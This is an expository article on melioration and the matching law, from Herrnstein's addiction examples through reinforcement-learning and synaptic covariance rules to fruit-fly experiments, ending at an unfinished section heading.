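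Unstable crossings arise when an option improves with use. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an evening of exercise is worth 2 + 8p₁, where p₁ is the share of evenings spent exercising, and an evening on the sofa is always worth 6. The two values cross at p₁ = 1/2. Someone who starts by exercising one evening in four gets only 4 from each of those evenings, so they give up exercise and get 6 every evening. If they had exercised every evening, they would have got 10 from each. *Melioration* (Herrnstein and Prelec, 1991) gives the frequency of exercise as an example of a choice that can be predictably poor by the person's own preferences.

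### When melioration loses reward

The matching law describes how an animal eventually divides its choices between options. Melioration adds a process that leads to that division, so it also predicts how the animal's choices will shift from any starting point, even if the animal gets less reward as they shift. Vaughan (1981), in *Melioration, matching, and maximization*, tested such a prediction with pigeons, and Tunney and Shanks (2002), in *A re‐examination of melioration and rational choice*, did so with people.

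The theory also predicts when the animal will lose out. The average reward per choice is p₁v₁ + (1 − p₁)v₂, and its slope with respect to p₁ is

(v₁ − v₂) + [p₁ dv₁/dp₁ + (1 − p₁) dv₂/dp₁].

The term in round brackets is the direct gain from moving a choice to option 1. The term in square brackets is how that move changes the reward from all the other choices. A maximiser stops shifting its choices when the whole expression is zero, while a meliorator considers only the direct gain. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, proved more generally that any algorithm will match if it meets the stationary condition for maximum average reward except that it ignores the effect of past choices on outcomes.

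On two interval schedules like those used in the laboratory, the effects in square brackets cancel at the matching point, so a meliorator does as well as the best random strategy. This makes melioration a plausible candidate for the general habit. *Matching provides efficient decisions* simulated many choice situations and found that repeated matching, a form of melioration, reached about 92% of the possible maximum on average.

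In the tennis example the effects do not cancel. The table assumes that each shot's success changes in a straight line between Herrnstein's figures.

| Share of lobs | Points per lob | Points per passing shot | Points per shot overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 39% | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 67% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

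A player who lobs 39% of the time wins the most points, 44 in 100. At that rate, lobs succeed much more often than passing shots, so a meliorator lobs more and more until each shot wins 37 points in 100.

Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, call an effect of this kind an internality, by analogy with the economist's externality. The person ignores harm that their choice does to themselves. The paper gives this effect a weight μ, which is 0 for a meliorator and 1 for a maximiser. Even a rough allowance for a choice's side effects can help a lot. If the tennis player multiplies the term in square brackets by 0.5, they lob 48% of the time and recover almost nine-tenths of the lost points.

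In one example from the literature, a person has free caviar and free hamburgers. Caviar tastes less special the more often they eat it, while hamburgers always taste the same. A maximiser, who wants the most enjoyment overall, rations the caviar so that it stays special. A meliorator, who picks whichever food is better at the moment, keeps eating caviar until it is no better than a hamburger. From then on, every meal is no more enjoyable than a hamburger, so the meliorator would be no worse off without caviar.

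### Addiction as many small choices

Herrnstein and Drazen Prelec applied the theory to addiction. A person becomes an alcoholic through many small choices, each nearly harmless, rather than by deciding to on a particular day. Herrnstein and Prelec call this distributed choice. In their account, the more a person uses an addictive drug, the less pleasure each use gives, and heavy use also makes alternatives such as work and family life less rewarding.

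The following numbers are made up. If x is the share of occasions on which the person takes the drug, one use is worth 16 − 14x and one occasion spent on something else is worth 8 − 4x.

| Share of occasions with the drug | Value of using it | Value of the alternative | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 13.2 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

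Melioration leads to 80% use, where the person gets little from the drug and little from anything else. Use gets this high partly because the alternatives have deteriorated. If they had kept their original value of 8, use would have levelled off at 57%. Herrnstein and colleagues describe the same paradox in the workaholic, whose overwork makes home life worse and so makes work relatively more attractive.

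The best pattern is occasional use, at 20%. At that rate, however, each use is worth 13.2 and the alternative only 7.2, so a meliorator will use more often. Abstinence gives 8.0, far better than the 4.8 a meliorator gets when the option is available, so the person gains from losing the option altogether. Herrnstein points out that standard rational choice theory has trouble explaining this, because a maximiser can always ignore an extra option.

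He also considers a tax on the drug. In this example, a tax worth 2 per use reduces use from 80% to 60% and raises the average value to 5.6, even after subtracting the tax and assuming the person gets none of it back. The same tax would leave a maximiser worse off.

Heyman (2013), in *Addiction*, defends a theory of the same form against the view that addiction is a brain disease that removes the ability to refuse. In the American surveys he cites, most people who had been dependent on an illegal drug were no longer dependent by about age 30, and about 80% were no longer dependent by about 42. Most had quit without treatment, and quitting was associated with money worries, fear of jail and pressure from family. Heyman estimated from curves fitted to one large survey that half of those dependent on cocaine had stopped within about four years, compared with about 15 years for alcohol.

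These figures are good evidence that drug use responds to its consequences, but weaker evidence for melioration, since a maximiser would also quit if circumstances changed enough. A meliorator at a stable point should stay there until something moves the curves. In Heyman's account, better alternatives can move them. If a new job or a child raised the value of the alternative in the made-up example to 12 − 4x, use would fall from 80% to 40%.

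### Over what period, and between which options?

The equation compares the current reward rates of the two options, but an animal can only estimate these from rewards over some period. If the true reward probabilities are 40% and 30%, an agent that compares its last ten choices of each option will find the worse one ahead about 24% of the time. Using 100 choices of each reduces this to about 6%, but makes the agent slow to notice any change.

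In *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, Gallistel argues that no choice of period fits what rats do. He and his colleagues let rats earn pleasurable brain stimulation by holding down two levers on interval schedules, with reward rates in ratios from 9:1 to 1:9. The schedules changed without warning during each session. A meliorating rat would have to try intermediate divisions of its time, keeping to each for long enough to compare the returns. The rats often went from one steady division to a very different one in fewer than five rounds of visits, and occasionally in one. Gallistel concludes that matching is a fixed policy in which the rat estimates the income from each lever and divides its time in proportion. Because income on an interval schedule hardly depends on how the rat divides its time, the rat does not need to find a balance by trial and error.

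This is strong evidence against gradual melioration in those rats. It is weaker evidence about animals new to a schedule, since Gallistel's rats met unpredictable changes day after day and could have learned to expect them. A meliorationist can also reply that the averaging period affects how fast an animal approaches the resting points and how much it wobbles around them, but not where they are. That reply keeps the prediction of where behaviour settles but leaves the process vague, and the process was much of the theory's content. In *Rationality, melioration and law-of-effect models for choice*, Staddon (1992) complained that melioration is poorly defined, though he also thought rational choice theory too flexible.

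It is also unclear what counts as one option. Heyman imagines a dinner guest whose host keeps offering brandy. If the guest compares one more brandy with no brandy, they take the brandy every time. If they compare whole evenings, and the hangover and family quarrel are bad enough, they never take the first glass. In both cases the guest picks the better option. Likewise, a tennis player who treated "40% lobs" and "67% lobs" as two options and compared their results would get close to the maximum by meliorating.

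*The active time model of concurrent choice* (Cleaveland and Roma, 2024) treats a pigeon on two interval schedules as choosing between staying and switching instead of between left and right. In the model, the time since the bird's last peck controls this choice. The paper shows that pigeons in several experiments were most likely to switch soon after a peck, which supports the model. The model also accounts for four sets of findings that melioration only partly explains, including how the chance of switching varies with the number of consecutive pecks on the same key.

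Herrnstein and colleagues take the two alternatives in an experiment as given. In a footnote they mention a fuller version of the theory, in which melioration also shapes which options a person considers. Without such an account, a theorist can explain almost any success or failure by redefining the options afterwards, much as a defender of maximising can by adding drawbacks to the calculation.

### Why people sometimes escape

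People do avoid these traps. They refuse drugs for fear of addiction, eat little during the day so they can enjoy dinner, and put up with boring exercise. Herrnstein and colleagues accept that melioration is "clearly inadequate" as a general theory of human choice, and ask instead what makes people weigh indirect effects more or less heavily.

They suggest two reasons why people ignore them. A person may not know that overwork is harming their family, or may not see what to do about it. Or they may understand the situation and still find the immediate reward too tempting. Clear information should help much more in the first case than in the second. *How do people choose between local and global bookkeeping?* (1996) argues that melioration is probably important in new addictions, but that something else must explain why people who have learned to judge their choices as a whole so often slip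 back. It suggests that the explanation is a kind of bargaining between a person's present and future selves.

Allowing people to fall anywhere between the two extremes makes the theory more realistic and harder to refute. In the tennis example, every share of lobs from 39% to 67% fits some value of μ between 0 and 1. Herrnstein and colleagues admit that they have no full theory of μ. Researchers can still test the idea by predicting beforehand which conditions will raise μ, such as making the effects of past choices show up sooner.

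Some economists said that examples like the tennis one are too complicated to bring out people's natural tendency to maximise. Herrnstein replied that few decisions in ordinary life are simpler, so a tendency that disappears in such cases must be fragile. That seems a fair point about how people behave, but it doesn't show that melioration replaces maximising.

### Two players who both meliorate

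Apesteguia (2001), in *A Characterization of Melioration in Game Theoretic Frameworks*, extended the theory to situations in which an agent's rewards also depend on what others do. In his example, if the other player never chooses option 1, melioration leads a player to choose it 70% of the time, when 40% would be best. If the other player always chooses option 1, melioration and maximisation both lead the first player never to choose it. Whether melioration lowers a player's reward can therefore depend on what the other player does. Apesteguia proved that, under certain conditions on the rewards, there is a combination of choices at which every player is matching, but that such a combination need not be stable.

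In the standard games of game theory, a player's reward in each round depends only on what the two players do in that round. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If a player mixes actions at an equilibrium, each action used must give that player the same average reward, since otherwise the player would gain by dropping the worse one. This is the matching condition, so two players who both match while mixing all their actions are at a Nash equilibrium.

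Zschache used simulations to study whether learners get there. Each agent averaged all its past rewards from each action and usually chose the action with the higher average. It chose at random 10% of the time, or 20% in games where the only equilibrium is mixed. It had no information about the other player's choices or rewards.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After 1,000 rounds, nearly all of the 10,000 pairs were defecting, apart from the occasional random choice. Defecting harms the other player, so even a player who considered every effect of their choice on their own rewards within a round would defect.

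In a coordination game, where the players want to make the same choice, most pairs did so, but they did not always settle on the better of the two options. Their choice depended partly on the rewards for failing to coordinate. When a player who chose B alone got 10 and one who chose A alone got nothing, almost every pair settled on B.

Zschache also simulated an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to commit a crime and the other whether to inspect. In the long run, the offenders committed crimes half the time, however severe the punishment. The crime rate settles where inspecting and not inspecting pay the inspector equally, and the punishment does not affect that comparison. Heavier punishment did reduce crime for a long initial period, which may be why it deterred people in experiments that lasted only 15 rounds.

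Some pairs of simulated players never settled. In Shapley's game, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie pays both players nothing, each action became common and then rare in turn. The swings did not get smaller, and each took longer than the last, probably because each new reward changes a long-run average less than the one before. The game has an equilibrium in which both players choose each action a third of the time, but the simulated players did not move towards it.

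## How simple learning rules produce matching

The mathematics behind melioration and maximisation is nearly the same, although the two look like opposites. In the 2000s, the computational neuroscientists Sebastian Seung, Yonatan Loewenstein, Yutaka Sakai and Tomoki Fukai showed that an agent can end up matching by following a rule for maximising reward, if the rule leaves out the effect of past choices on present reward. The agent needs no built-in tendency to match and doesn't have to work out how much reward each option gives.

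### Half of a gradient

If an agent chooses option a with probability pₐ, and ⟨r|a⟩ is that option's reward per choice, its average reward per trial is

⟨r⟩ = Σ pₐ⟨r|a⟩.

The agent controls these probabilities through some set of adjustable numbers, such as the strengths of synapses in a brain or the parameters of a program. Let w be one of them. A small change in w alters the average reward at the rate

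∂⟨r⟩/∂w = Σ (∂pₐ/∂w)⟨r|a⟩ + Σ pₐ(∂⟨r|a⟩/∂w).

As in the tennis example, the first sum is the direct effect of moving choices to options that currently yield more reward, and the second is the indirect effect of that move on how much reward the options yield.

At a maximum, the two sums add up to zero for every adjustable number. To reach it, an agent has to learn how each option's payoff responds to its own habits, which is hard if it knows little about its environment. Sakai and Fukai asked what happens if the agent leaves out the second sum and aims only for

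Σ (∂pₐ/∂w)⟨r|a⟩ = 0.

The probabilities add up to 1, so choosing option 1 more often means choosing another option less often. If a small share ε moves from option 2 to option 1, the sum becomes ε(⟨r|1⟩ − ⟨r|2⟩), which is zero only when the two options have the same reward per choice. The same holds for every pair of options the agent uses, and equal reward per choice across those options is the matching law.

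The proof assumes a finite number of fixed options, choices at discrete times, and enough adjustable parameters to shift the choice probabilities in any direction. It holds for any reward schedule and any procedure that reaches the condition, and melioration is only one of many such procedures.

### A task in which matching costs nearly half the reward

Sakai and Fukai illustrated the difference with a task in which the chance of a reward depends on the current choice and the previous one.

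| | Previous choice was option 1 | Previous choice was option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose option 1 now | 0 | 1 |
| Choose option 2 now | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Option 1 always gives a reward after option 2 but never gives one twice in a row. Choosing option 1 also halves the chance that option 2 will give a reward on the next trial.

Consider first an agent that chooses option 1 with the same probability p on every trial, whatever it did before. Its previous choice was option 1 with probability p, so

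⟨r|1⟩ = 1 − p and ⟨r|2⟩ = 0.2p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 − 0.2p.

The direct effect of raising p is the difference between these, 0.6 − 0.8p. The indirect effect is −0.2 − 0.8p, which is negative for every p because choosing option 1 more often makes both options worse.

| Share of option 1 | Reward per choice, option 1 | Reward per choice, option 2 | Average reward | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
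| 0% | not chosen | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.45 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.8 |

The agent matches when it chooses option 1 on 75% of trials, which earns it 0.25 per trial. It would earn the most, 0.45 per trial, by choosing option 1 on 25% of trials. It would earn 0.40 per trial if it never chose option 1.

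An agent that remembers its last choice can do better than any of these. If it alternates strictly between the options, option 1 gives a reward every time and option 2 gives one 20% of the time, so the agent averages 0.60 rewards per choice.

### Remembering recent choices

An agent that doesn't know these formulas has to estimate the slope from its own choices and rewards. It can do this with REINFORCE, a family of policy-gradient methods that change a policy's parameters in the estimated direction of higher average reward. In his MIT course note *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum of policy search*, Seung (2004) showed that REINFORCE rules can lead to matching, maximising or something in between, depending on how long the agent remembers its choices.

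In the two-option version, the agent adjusts a single number q, the log odds of choosing option 1, log(p/(1 − p)). After each choice it computes an eligibility e, which is 1 − p if it chose option 1 and −p if it chose option 2. An agent that chooses option 1 with probability 0.9 therefore has an eligibility of 0.1 after choosing it, and −0.9 after choosing option 2. The average over many trials is zero. The agent then changes q by

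Δq = ηhe,

where h is the reward and η a small learning rate. A reward for option 1 makes option 1 more likely in future, a reward for option 2 makes it less likely, and a trial without a reward changes nothing.

With probability p the agent chooses option 1, and the average update is then η(1 − p)⟨r|1⟩. With probability 1 − p it chooses option 2, and the average is −ηp⟨r|2⟩. Over all trials, the average change is

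ηp(1 − p)(⟨r|1⟩ − ⟨r|2⟩).

While the agent is using both options, this is zero only when both give the same reward per choice. So the rule settles at matching, although the agent never calculates either option's reward per choice.

To take account of its earlier choices, the agent can replace e with an eligibility trace, a decaying memory of recent actions:

ê(t) = βê(t − 1) + e(t).

Here β is the fraction of the trace that survives from one trial to the next, not the softmax parameter. (In the online copy of Seung's memo, β appears in front of the wrong term.) With the trace, a reward strengthens the latest choice and, to a lesser extent, the choices before it.

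A simpler trace, which adds up the eligibilities of the last few trials without decay, shows why this helps. If p is 0.5 and the agent chose option 1 on seven of the last ten trials, the trace is 7 − 5 = 2. If rewards tend to arrive after such runs, q goes up. The agent is comparing its rewards in stretches when it chose option 1 more often than usual with its rewards in stretches when it chose it less often, which gives it information about marginal income.

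In Sakai and Fukai's task, reward depends on only the last two choices, so we can calculate the decaying trace's effect exactly. The average reward on the next trial is 0.2(1 − p) after a choice of option 1 and 0.4 + 0.6p after a choice of option 2. The difference, −0.2 − 0.8p, is the indirect effect from the table. Since the trace gives the previous choice a weight of β, the rule settles where the direct effect plus β times the indirect effect is zero. In this task, β has the same role as the weight μ that Herrnstein and colleagues gave to indirect effects.

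| Trace decay β | Share of option 1 | Average reward | Variance of the trace, relative to no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 28% | 0.45 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 25% | 0.45 | 50 |

The last column shows the drawback of a long memory. A long trace includes many choices that had nothing to do with the present reward, which makes each update noisier. Taking smaller steps averages out the noise but slows learning. A short trace gives a less noisy estimate of the slope, but the estimate is biased because it misses delayed effects. Seung cites a result by Baxter and Bartlett that the bias disappears as β approaches 1, while the variance grows without limit. The trace needs to last much longer than the effects of a choice.

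Seung suggests that matching may be a good compromise for an animal, since a short memory lets it learn quickly and adapt when the environment changes. This is plausible, but the memo has no simulations showing how much an animal would gain. Matching is a poor compromise in Sakai and Fukai's task, where a trace with β = 0.5 would recover almost nine-tenths of the reward lost by matching and be only a third more variable. A short trace would recover less where choices have effects over dozens of trials.

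On two interval schedules like the mice's tubes, by contrast, leaving out the trace doesn't reduce reward, because matching is already the best random strategy there. A learning rule without the trace is therefore an example of the general habit that the maximising view needed to explain Herrnstein's pigeons. A bird that follows such a rule doesn't have to be guided by tiny differences in total reward, because each reward strengthens the peck that produced it, and this gradually moves the bird to the best split.

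### Synapses that measure covariance

Much of an animal's learning probably takes place through changes in the strength of its synapses. Loewenstein and Seung (2006), in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, proved a general result about rules for such changes. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and is positive when they tend to be high at the same times. In a covariance rule, the average change in a synapse is proportional to the covariance between reward and neural activity. For example, a synapse might change by

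ΔW = φ(R − E[R])N,

where R is the reward, E[R] the average of recent rewards, N the activity of a neuron and φ a small constant. Subtracting the mean from N instead of from R has the same average effect. The theorem states that matching is the generic outcome of such a rule.

Loewenstein sets out the steps in a later paper, *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* (2010). The key assumption is that neural activity affects reward only through the choice it leads to. Among trials on which the animal chose option 1, then, reward has nothing to do with how strongly a particular neuron fired. Any covariance must come from differences between trials on which the animal chose option 1 and those on which it chose option 2. For two options it works out as

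Cov(R, N) = p(1 − p)(⟨r|1⟩ − ⟨r|2⟩)(⟨N|1⟩ − ⟨N|2⟩),

where ⟨N|1⟩ and ⟨N|2⟩ are the neuron's average activities on the two sets of trials. If the neuron's activity differs with the choice, and the animal makes both choices, the covariance is zero only when the rewards per choice are equal.

Suppose a neuron fires 12 times when the animal chooses option 1 and twice when it chooses option 2. In Sakai and Fukai's task, the best random policy chooses option 1 on 25% of trials. Under that policy, the covariance between reward and the neuron's firing is 0.75, so the synapse is still growing and the animal chooses option 1 more and more. The covariance falls to 0.5 when choices are evenly split and to zero when 75% go to option 1.

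Seung's rule without a trace is also a covariance rule, with the eligibility as the measure of activity. The counterpart to the other end of Seung's spectrum is a rule in which synapses change with the sum of the covariances between present reward and all past activities. Loewenstein and Seung proved that maximising is the generic outcome of this rule.

*Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* adds that, when synapses change slowly, the probability of each choice follows on average

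dpᵢ/dt = ηpᵢ(⟨r|i⟩ − ⟨r⟩).

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a type spreads through a population when it reproduces faster than average. It is a form of melioration, in which the agent chooses an option more often as long as that option yields more reward than the agent's average. The wiring of the network affects only the learning rate η. In the networks Loewenstein analysed, η was proportional to p(1 − p) raised to some power between 0 and 1. With a power of 1, an agent that chooses one option 95% of the time learns about a fifth as fast as one that splits its choices evenly, so it keeps trying the other option for a long time.

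Gallistel's rats could switch from one division of their time to another within a few visits, which seems hard to explain by any such gradual process. In *Covariance-Based Synaptic Plasticity in an Attractor Network Model Accounts for Fast Adaptation*, Neiman and Loewenstein (2013) report that a covariance rule can account for both these fast changes and matching in a network with a few stable patterns of activity. So Gallistel's observations are evidence against slow melioration in those rats, but not against every covariance rule.

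### Why an actor-critic matches and Q-learning does not

Two standard reinforcement learning methods behave differently in Sakai and Fukai's task. One is the actor-critic. The actor keeps a preference for each option and turns the preferences into choice probabilities with the softmax rule. In the version without states, the critic keeps a running estimate of the average reward. After each trial, the agent subtracts this estimate from the reward and adds a small multiple of the difference to the preference for the option it chose.

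The preference for option a therefore changes on average in proportion to pₐ(⟨r|a⟩ − ⟨r⟩), and stops changing only when the option yields the average reward. If every option in use yields the average, they all yield the same reward, so the agent is matching. The preferences don't represent amounts of reward, so they can drift as far apart as matching requires. For a split of 75% to 25% and a softmax β of 4, the gap is 0.27.

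In Q-learning without states, the agent instead estimates the reward from each option and feeds these estimates into the softmax rule. The estimates settle only when they equal the rewards per choice. If the agent were matching, its two estimates would therefore be equal, and softmax would make it choose each option half the time. But matching in this task requires choosing option 1 on 75% of trials, so a softmax Q-learner cannot match here.

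With a softmax β of 4, the agent's estimates and choices are consistent with each other when it chooses option 1 about 61% of the time. Option 1 then supplies 69% of its rewards, so the agent undermatches. It earns about 0.35 per trial, compared with 0.25 for matching. It earns more because noise pushes its choices towards an even split, which in this task happens to be closer to the best split than matching is.

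Sakai and Fukai's simulations agree with this analysis. The actor-critic, a meliorating rule and two other local rules all settled at matching. Q-learning did not settle there at any of the five values of β they tried, which ranged from 2 to 32. At β = 32 it eventually chose only option 2, probably because its estimate for option 1 had fallen so low that it almost never tried that option again.

The convergence theorem for Q-learning does not apply to this agent, because it has no record of its previous choice.

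The actor-critic also reproduces animal behaviour on simpler schedules. According to *The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law*, the same algorithm learns to choose the more frequently rewarded option on ratio schedules and to match on interval schedules. On ratio schedules, the agent's preference for the better option grows until it rarely chooses the other.

### The same rule with a better state

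Suppose the actor-critic can remember its last choice and keeps separate preferences for trials that follow option 1 and trials that follow option 2. After option 1, choosing option 1 again never gives a reward, and choosing option 2 gives one 20% of the time. After option 2, choosing option 1 always gives a reward, and choosing option 2 again gives one 40% of the time. In each case, the actor-critic learns to favour the option with the higher reward rate. It therefore learns to alternate strictly between the options, which gives an average of 0.60 rewards per trial, the maximum possible in this task.

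The learning rule is the same, but given the previous choice, the chance that option 1 will be rewarded is now either 0 or 1, however often the agent chooses it. The agent was ignoring the indirect effect of its habits on reward, and that effect is now zero.

Sakai and Fukai prove this more generally. They call a state correct if, together with the present action, it determines the probabilities of the reward and the next state, so that nothing else in the agent's history would improve the prediction. With a correct state, the rule that leaves out the effect of habits on outcomes has the same stationary condition as true maximisation. The agent still has to count the value of the state that an action leads to, which the critic now estimates. It can also get stuck at a point where no small change helps but a large one would.

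They tested this on a task in which reward depends on the present choice and the two before it. From the payoffs they give, we can calculate that an agent can earn at most 0.64 per trial with no memory, 0.77 if it remembers its last choice, and 0.90 if it remembers its last two. It earns 0.90 by choosing each option twice in a row before switching. In the simulations, the actor-critic reached this maximum when it remembered both choices. With less memory, it earned less than the maximum possible with that memory.

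Sakai and Fukai suggest that this may be why matching is so common. An animal in a new situation can't know which of the many details of its history matter, and if it misses the important ones it will tend to match. This is an attractive explanation, but as they acknowledge, it leaves open the hard part of the problem, which is how a brain finds the right details. The theory also predicts that once an animal has found them, it will stop matching if another strategy brings more reward.

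### Matching in fruit flies

Researchers can test the covariance rule in fruit flies, whose brains are small enough for the relevant synapses to be identified. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) trained flies one at a time in a Y-shaped chamber. The fly started each trial in an arm with clean air and chose between the other two arms, which contained different odours, by walking to the end of one. The reward was a half-second flash of red light that activated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons, which the researchers had made sensitive to light. The fly tasted sugar without getting full, so it could continue for hundreds of trials.

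In the main experiment, 18 flies each went through three blocks of 80 trials. Each odour had its own probability of gaining a reward, and the reward stayed available until the fly chose that odour. These probabilities changed between blocks. The flies' choice ratios followed their reward ratios closely, with slight undermatching. A model that weighted past rewards with an average timescale of seven trials predicted their choices best; the flies weren't simply repeating a choice after a reward and switching after a failure. After the block changed, they took 15 to 20 trials to settle.

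In a fly's brain, odours activate neurons called Kenyon cells, which signal to output neurons that make the fly more likely to reject an odour. When a reward arrives, dopamine neurons fire and the synapses from the active Kenyon cells weaken, so the fly becomes less likely to reject that odour. Rajagopalan and colleagues found no sign of learning in flies whose Kenyon cells lacked a particular dopamine receptor.

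When a fly chooses between two odours, its dopamine signal could represent either reward itself or reward minus expected reward. If it represents only reward, rewards can weaken the synapses for an odour, but nothing strengthens them again. The synapses for both odours eventually become weak, and the fly accepts either about equally. If the signal represents reward minus expected reward, a missing reward strengthens the synapses, and the learning rule is a covariance rule. In simulations, covariance rules of this kind produced matching, but the rule without an expectation did not.

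The researchers then fitted both kinds of rule to the choices of each of the 18 flies. On average, the rule with a reward expectation fitted better (P = 0.0018). The simpler rule fitted some flies better, and these flies tended to match less closely, as the theory predicts.

A more direct test made the dopamine neurons themselves sensitive to light, so that the flash bypassed any earlier stage at which the brain might subtract the expected reward. If this subtraction makes the flies match, they should now learn by the simpler rule. In simulations of that rule, a fly's preference levelled off at about 75% when one odour was always rewarded and the other never was, but no preference formed when the chances of reward were 80% and 20%. Eight flies did each version, and they behaved much like the simulations, with a significant preference only in the first. Flies rewarded through the sugar neurons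 learned in both.

Another 26 flies went through the three-block experiment with direct dopamine stimulation. They matched much less, and this time the simpler rule fitted better (P = 0.0164). The light might have been less effective at stimulating dopamine neurons deep in the brain, although the two kinds of stimulation produced similar learning in a different arena with light of similar intensity.

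This is good evidence that the flies' learning uses an expectation of reward, because removing the supposed source of the expectation changed behaviour in the way the theory predicted. It is weaker evidence for the exact rule, which Rajagopalan and colleagues reached by ruling out two other simple covariance rules. They point out that more complicated rules would also fit. They did not record the dopamine neurons to see whether their activity reflected an expectation, and a lack of preference in eight flies is not strong evidence by itself.

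They also propose testing flies with rewards that don't stay in place until collected. A fly using a covariance rule should then settle on the better odour, while one using another mechanism might keep choosing both, as mice often do.

### Why synapses might undermatch

The flies undermatched slightly, as most animals do. An exact covariance rule predicts strict matching, so its proponents have looked for imperfections in real synapses that would explain the difference.

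One possibility is that synapses do not subtract the mean completely. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, studied a rule that subtracts only a part of the mean reward and a part of the mean neural activity. Multiplying the fraction left over from one by the fraction left over from the other gives a number γ, the mistuning. If either subtraction is perfect, γ is zero. Otherwise, the average change in a synapse is proportional to

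Cov(R, N) + γE[R]E[N].

The extra term makes every synapse grow, whether or not that helps the animal, until something in the cell limits its strength. In one simulation, a mistuning of 0.1 made a synapse grow steadily, and the growth levelled off when Loewenstein added such a limit.

The effect on behaviour is much milder. The extra term strengthens the synapses for both options equally, which pulls choices towards an even split, while the covariance term pulls them towards matching. If the limit on synaptic strength is gentle, a mistuning of 0.1 gives a sensitivity of about 0.86 near an even split. The typical sensitivity of 0.8 would require a mistuning of about 0.16, which would occur, for instance, if 40% of each mean remained. A stiffer limit would require less mistuning to produce the same sensitivity.

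A mistuned rule also fails to correct fully for other biases in the brain. If the circuit that compares the options slightly favours the left one, an exact covariance rule adjusts the synapses until they cancel the bias. A mistuned rule leaves some of it in place, and the amount grows with the degree of undermatching. Other things being equal, animals with a lower sensitivity in Baum's equation should therefore also have a stronger standing preference for one side, which researchers could check in existing data.

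Katahira, Okanoya and Okada, in *Effects of Synaptic Weight Diffusion on Learning in Decision Making Networks*, found that even a perfectly tuned rule can undermatch when many synapses learn together. Each neuron's activity varies randomly from trial to trial, so each reward changes each synapse partly at random. At the matching point these changes average zero but continue, so the synapses' strengths spread further apart over time. The wider spread amplifies the random variation in the inputs, which makes choices noisier and moves them towards an even split.

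Their model network, with 1,000 synapses for each option, worked on interval schedules where matching meant choosing the richer option 69% of the time. When they started it at matching, its choices drifted towards an even split. With one learning rule and no limit on the strength of the synapses, the network later returned to matching. With a limit on their total strength, it settled into undermatching, which was greater the faster it learned. The drift away from matching occurs only if random variation in individual neurons is large enough to influence the choice, and it is weaker when neurons vary together.

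Katahira and colleagues argue that their explanation is more reliable than the mistuning one, because they found that in some tasks mistuning makes choices more extreme than matching, rather than less extreme. Other models undermatch because they don't use a covariance rule. In Soltani and Wang's model, only the synapses for the chosen option change, and Katahira and colleagues note that this rule is equivalent to Q-learning without states.

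Undermatching has many possible causes, so it is weak evidence about which learning rule a brain uses. Loewenstein says it is consistent with an approximate covariance rule but does not prove one. Iigaya and colleagues treat undermatching as a sensible strategy in a changing world, so it may not be an imperfection.

### Different mechanisms with the same outcome

Even perfect matching would leave the mechanism uncertain. In *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system*, Karin and Alon (2022) derive matching from how an animal moves. In their model, dopamine rises when the animal heads towards higher expected reward, which speeds it up, and falls when it heads away, which slows it down. As a result, the animal spends more time where expected reward is high. The share of time it spends at each place follows Baum's equation, with a sensitivity equal to the strength of the dopamine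 response divided by the neurons' resting activity. In recordings from mice, both are about five spikes per second, which gives a sensitivity of about 1. The animal needs an estimate of the expected reward in each place, but it doesn't have to learn how to divide its choices.

Some mechanisms that sound very different produce exactly the same choices. Suppose a bird keeps a fading record of its income from each of two keys, I₁ and I₂, and pecks key 1 with probability p = I₁/(I₁ + I₂). After each peck, it multiplies both records by 1 − k, where k is a small number, and adds k times the reward to the record for the key it pecked. The resulting change in p is

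Δp = (k/M)h(a − p),

where M is the new total of the two records, h is the reward, and a is 1 if the bird pecked key 1 and 0 if it pecked key 2. Since a − p is Seung's eligibility, this is his rule without a trace, applied to p instead of to the log odds, with a learning rate that falls when rewards have been plentiful. *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* points out this equivalence. A bird that deliberately divides its pecks in proportion to its income, and one whose synapses follow half of the gradient of average reward, could therefore make the same choices on every trial.

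Researchers would have to intervene in the brain to tell such birds apart. Loewenstein proposes recording neurons involved in the decision and making the reward depend on both the animal's choice and the neurons' random fluctuations. If a covariance rule is changing the synapses of those neurons, the usual relation between choices and income should no longer hold. An animal that keeps records of income in one part of its brain and makes random choices with another should keep matching.

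## The view that reward-guided choice needs no learned reward values

Unlike a bird that keeps a record of its income, a bird whose synapses follow a covariance rule has not learned how much food each key gives. Several psychologists and neuroscientists think that much of animal and human choice works without that kind of knowledge. Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, argued that rewards may change an animal's policy directly, so it learns what to do without learning action values. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, proposed that a habit grows stronger whenever an animal repeats an action, whatever the outcome. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, combined habits of this kind with working memory, which holds a few items for a short time. The combination explained people's learning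 better than stored reward values did.

### Changing the policy directly

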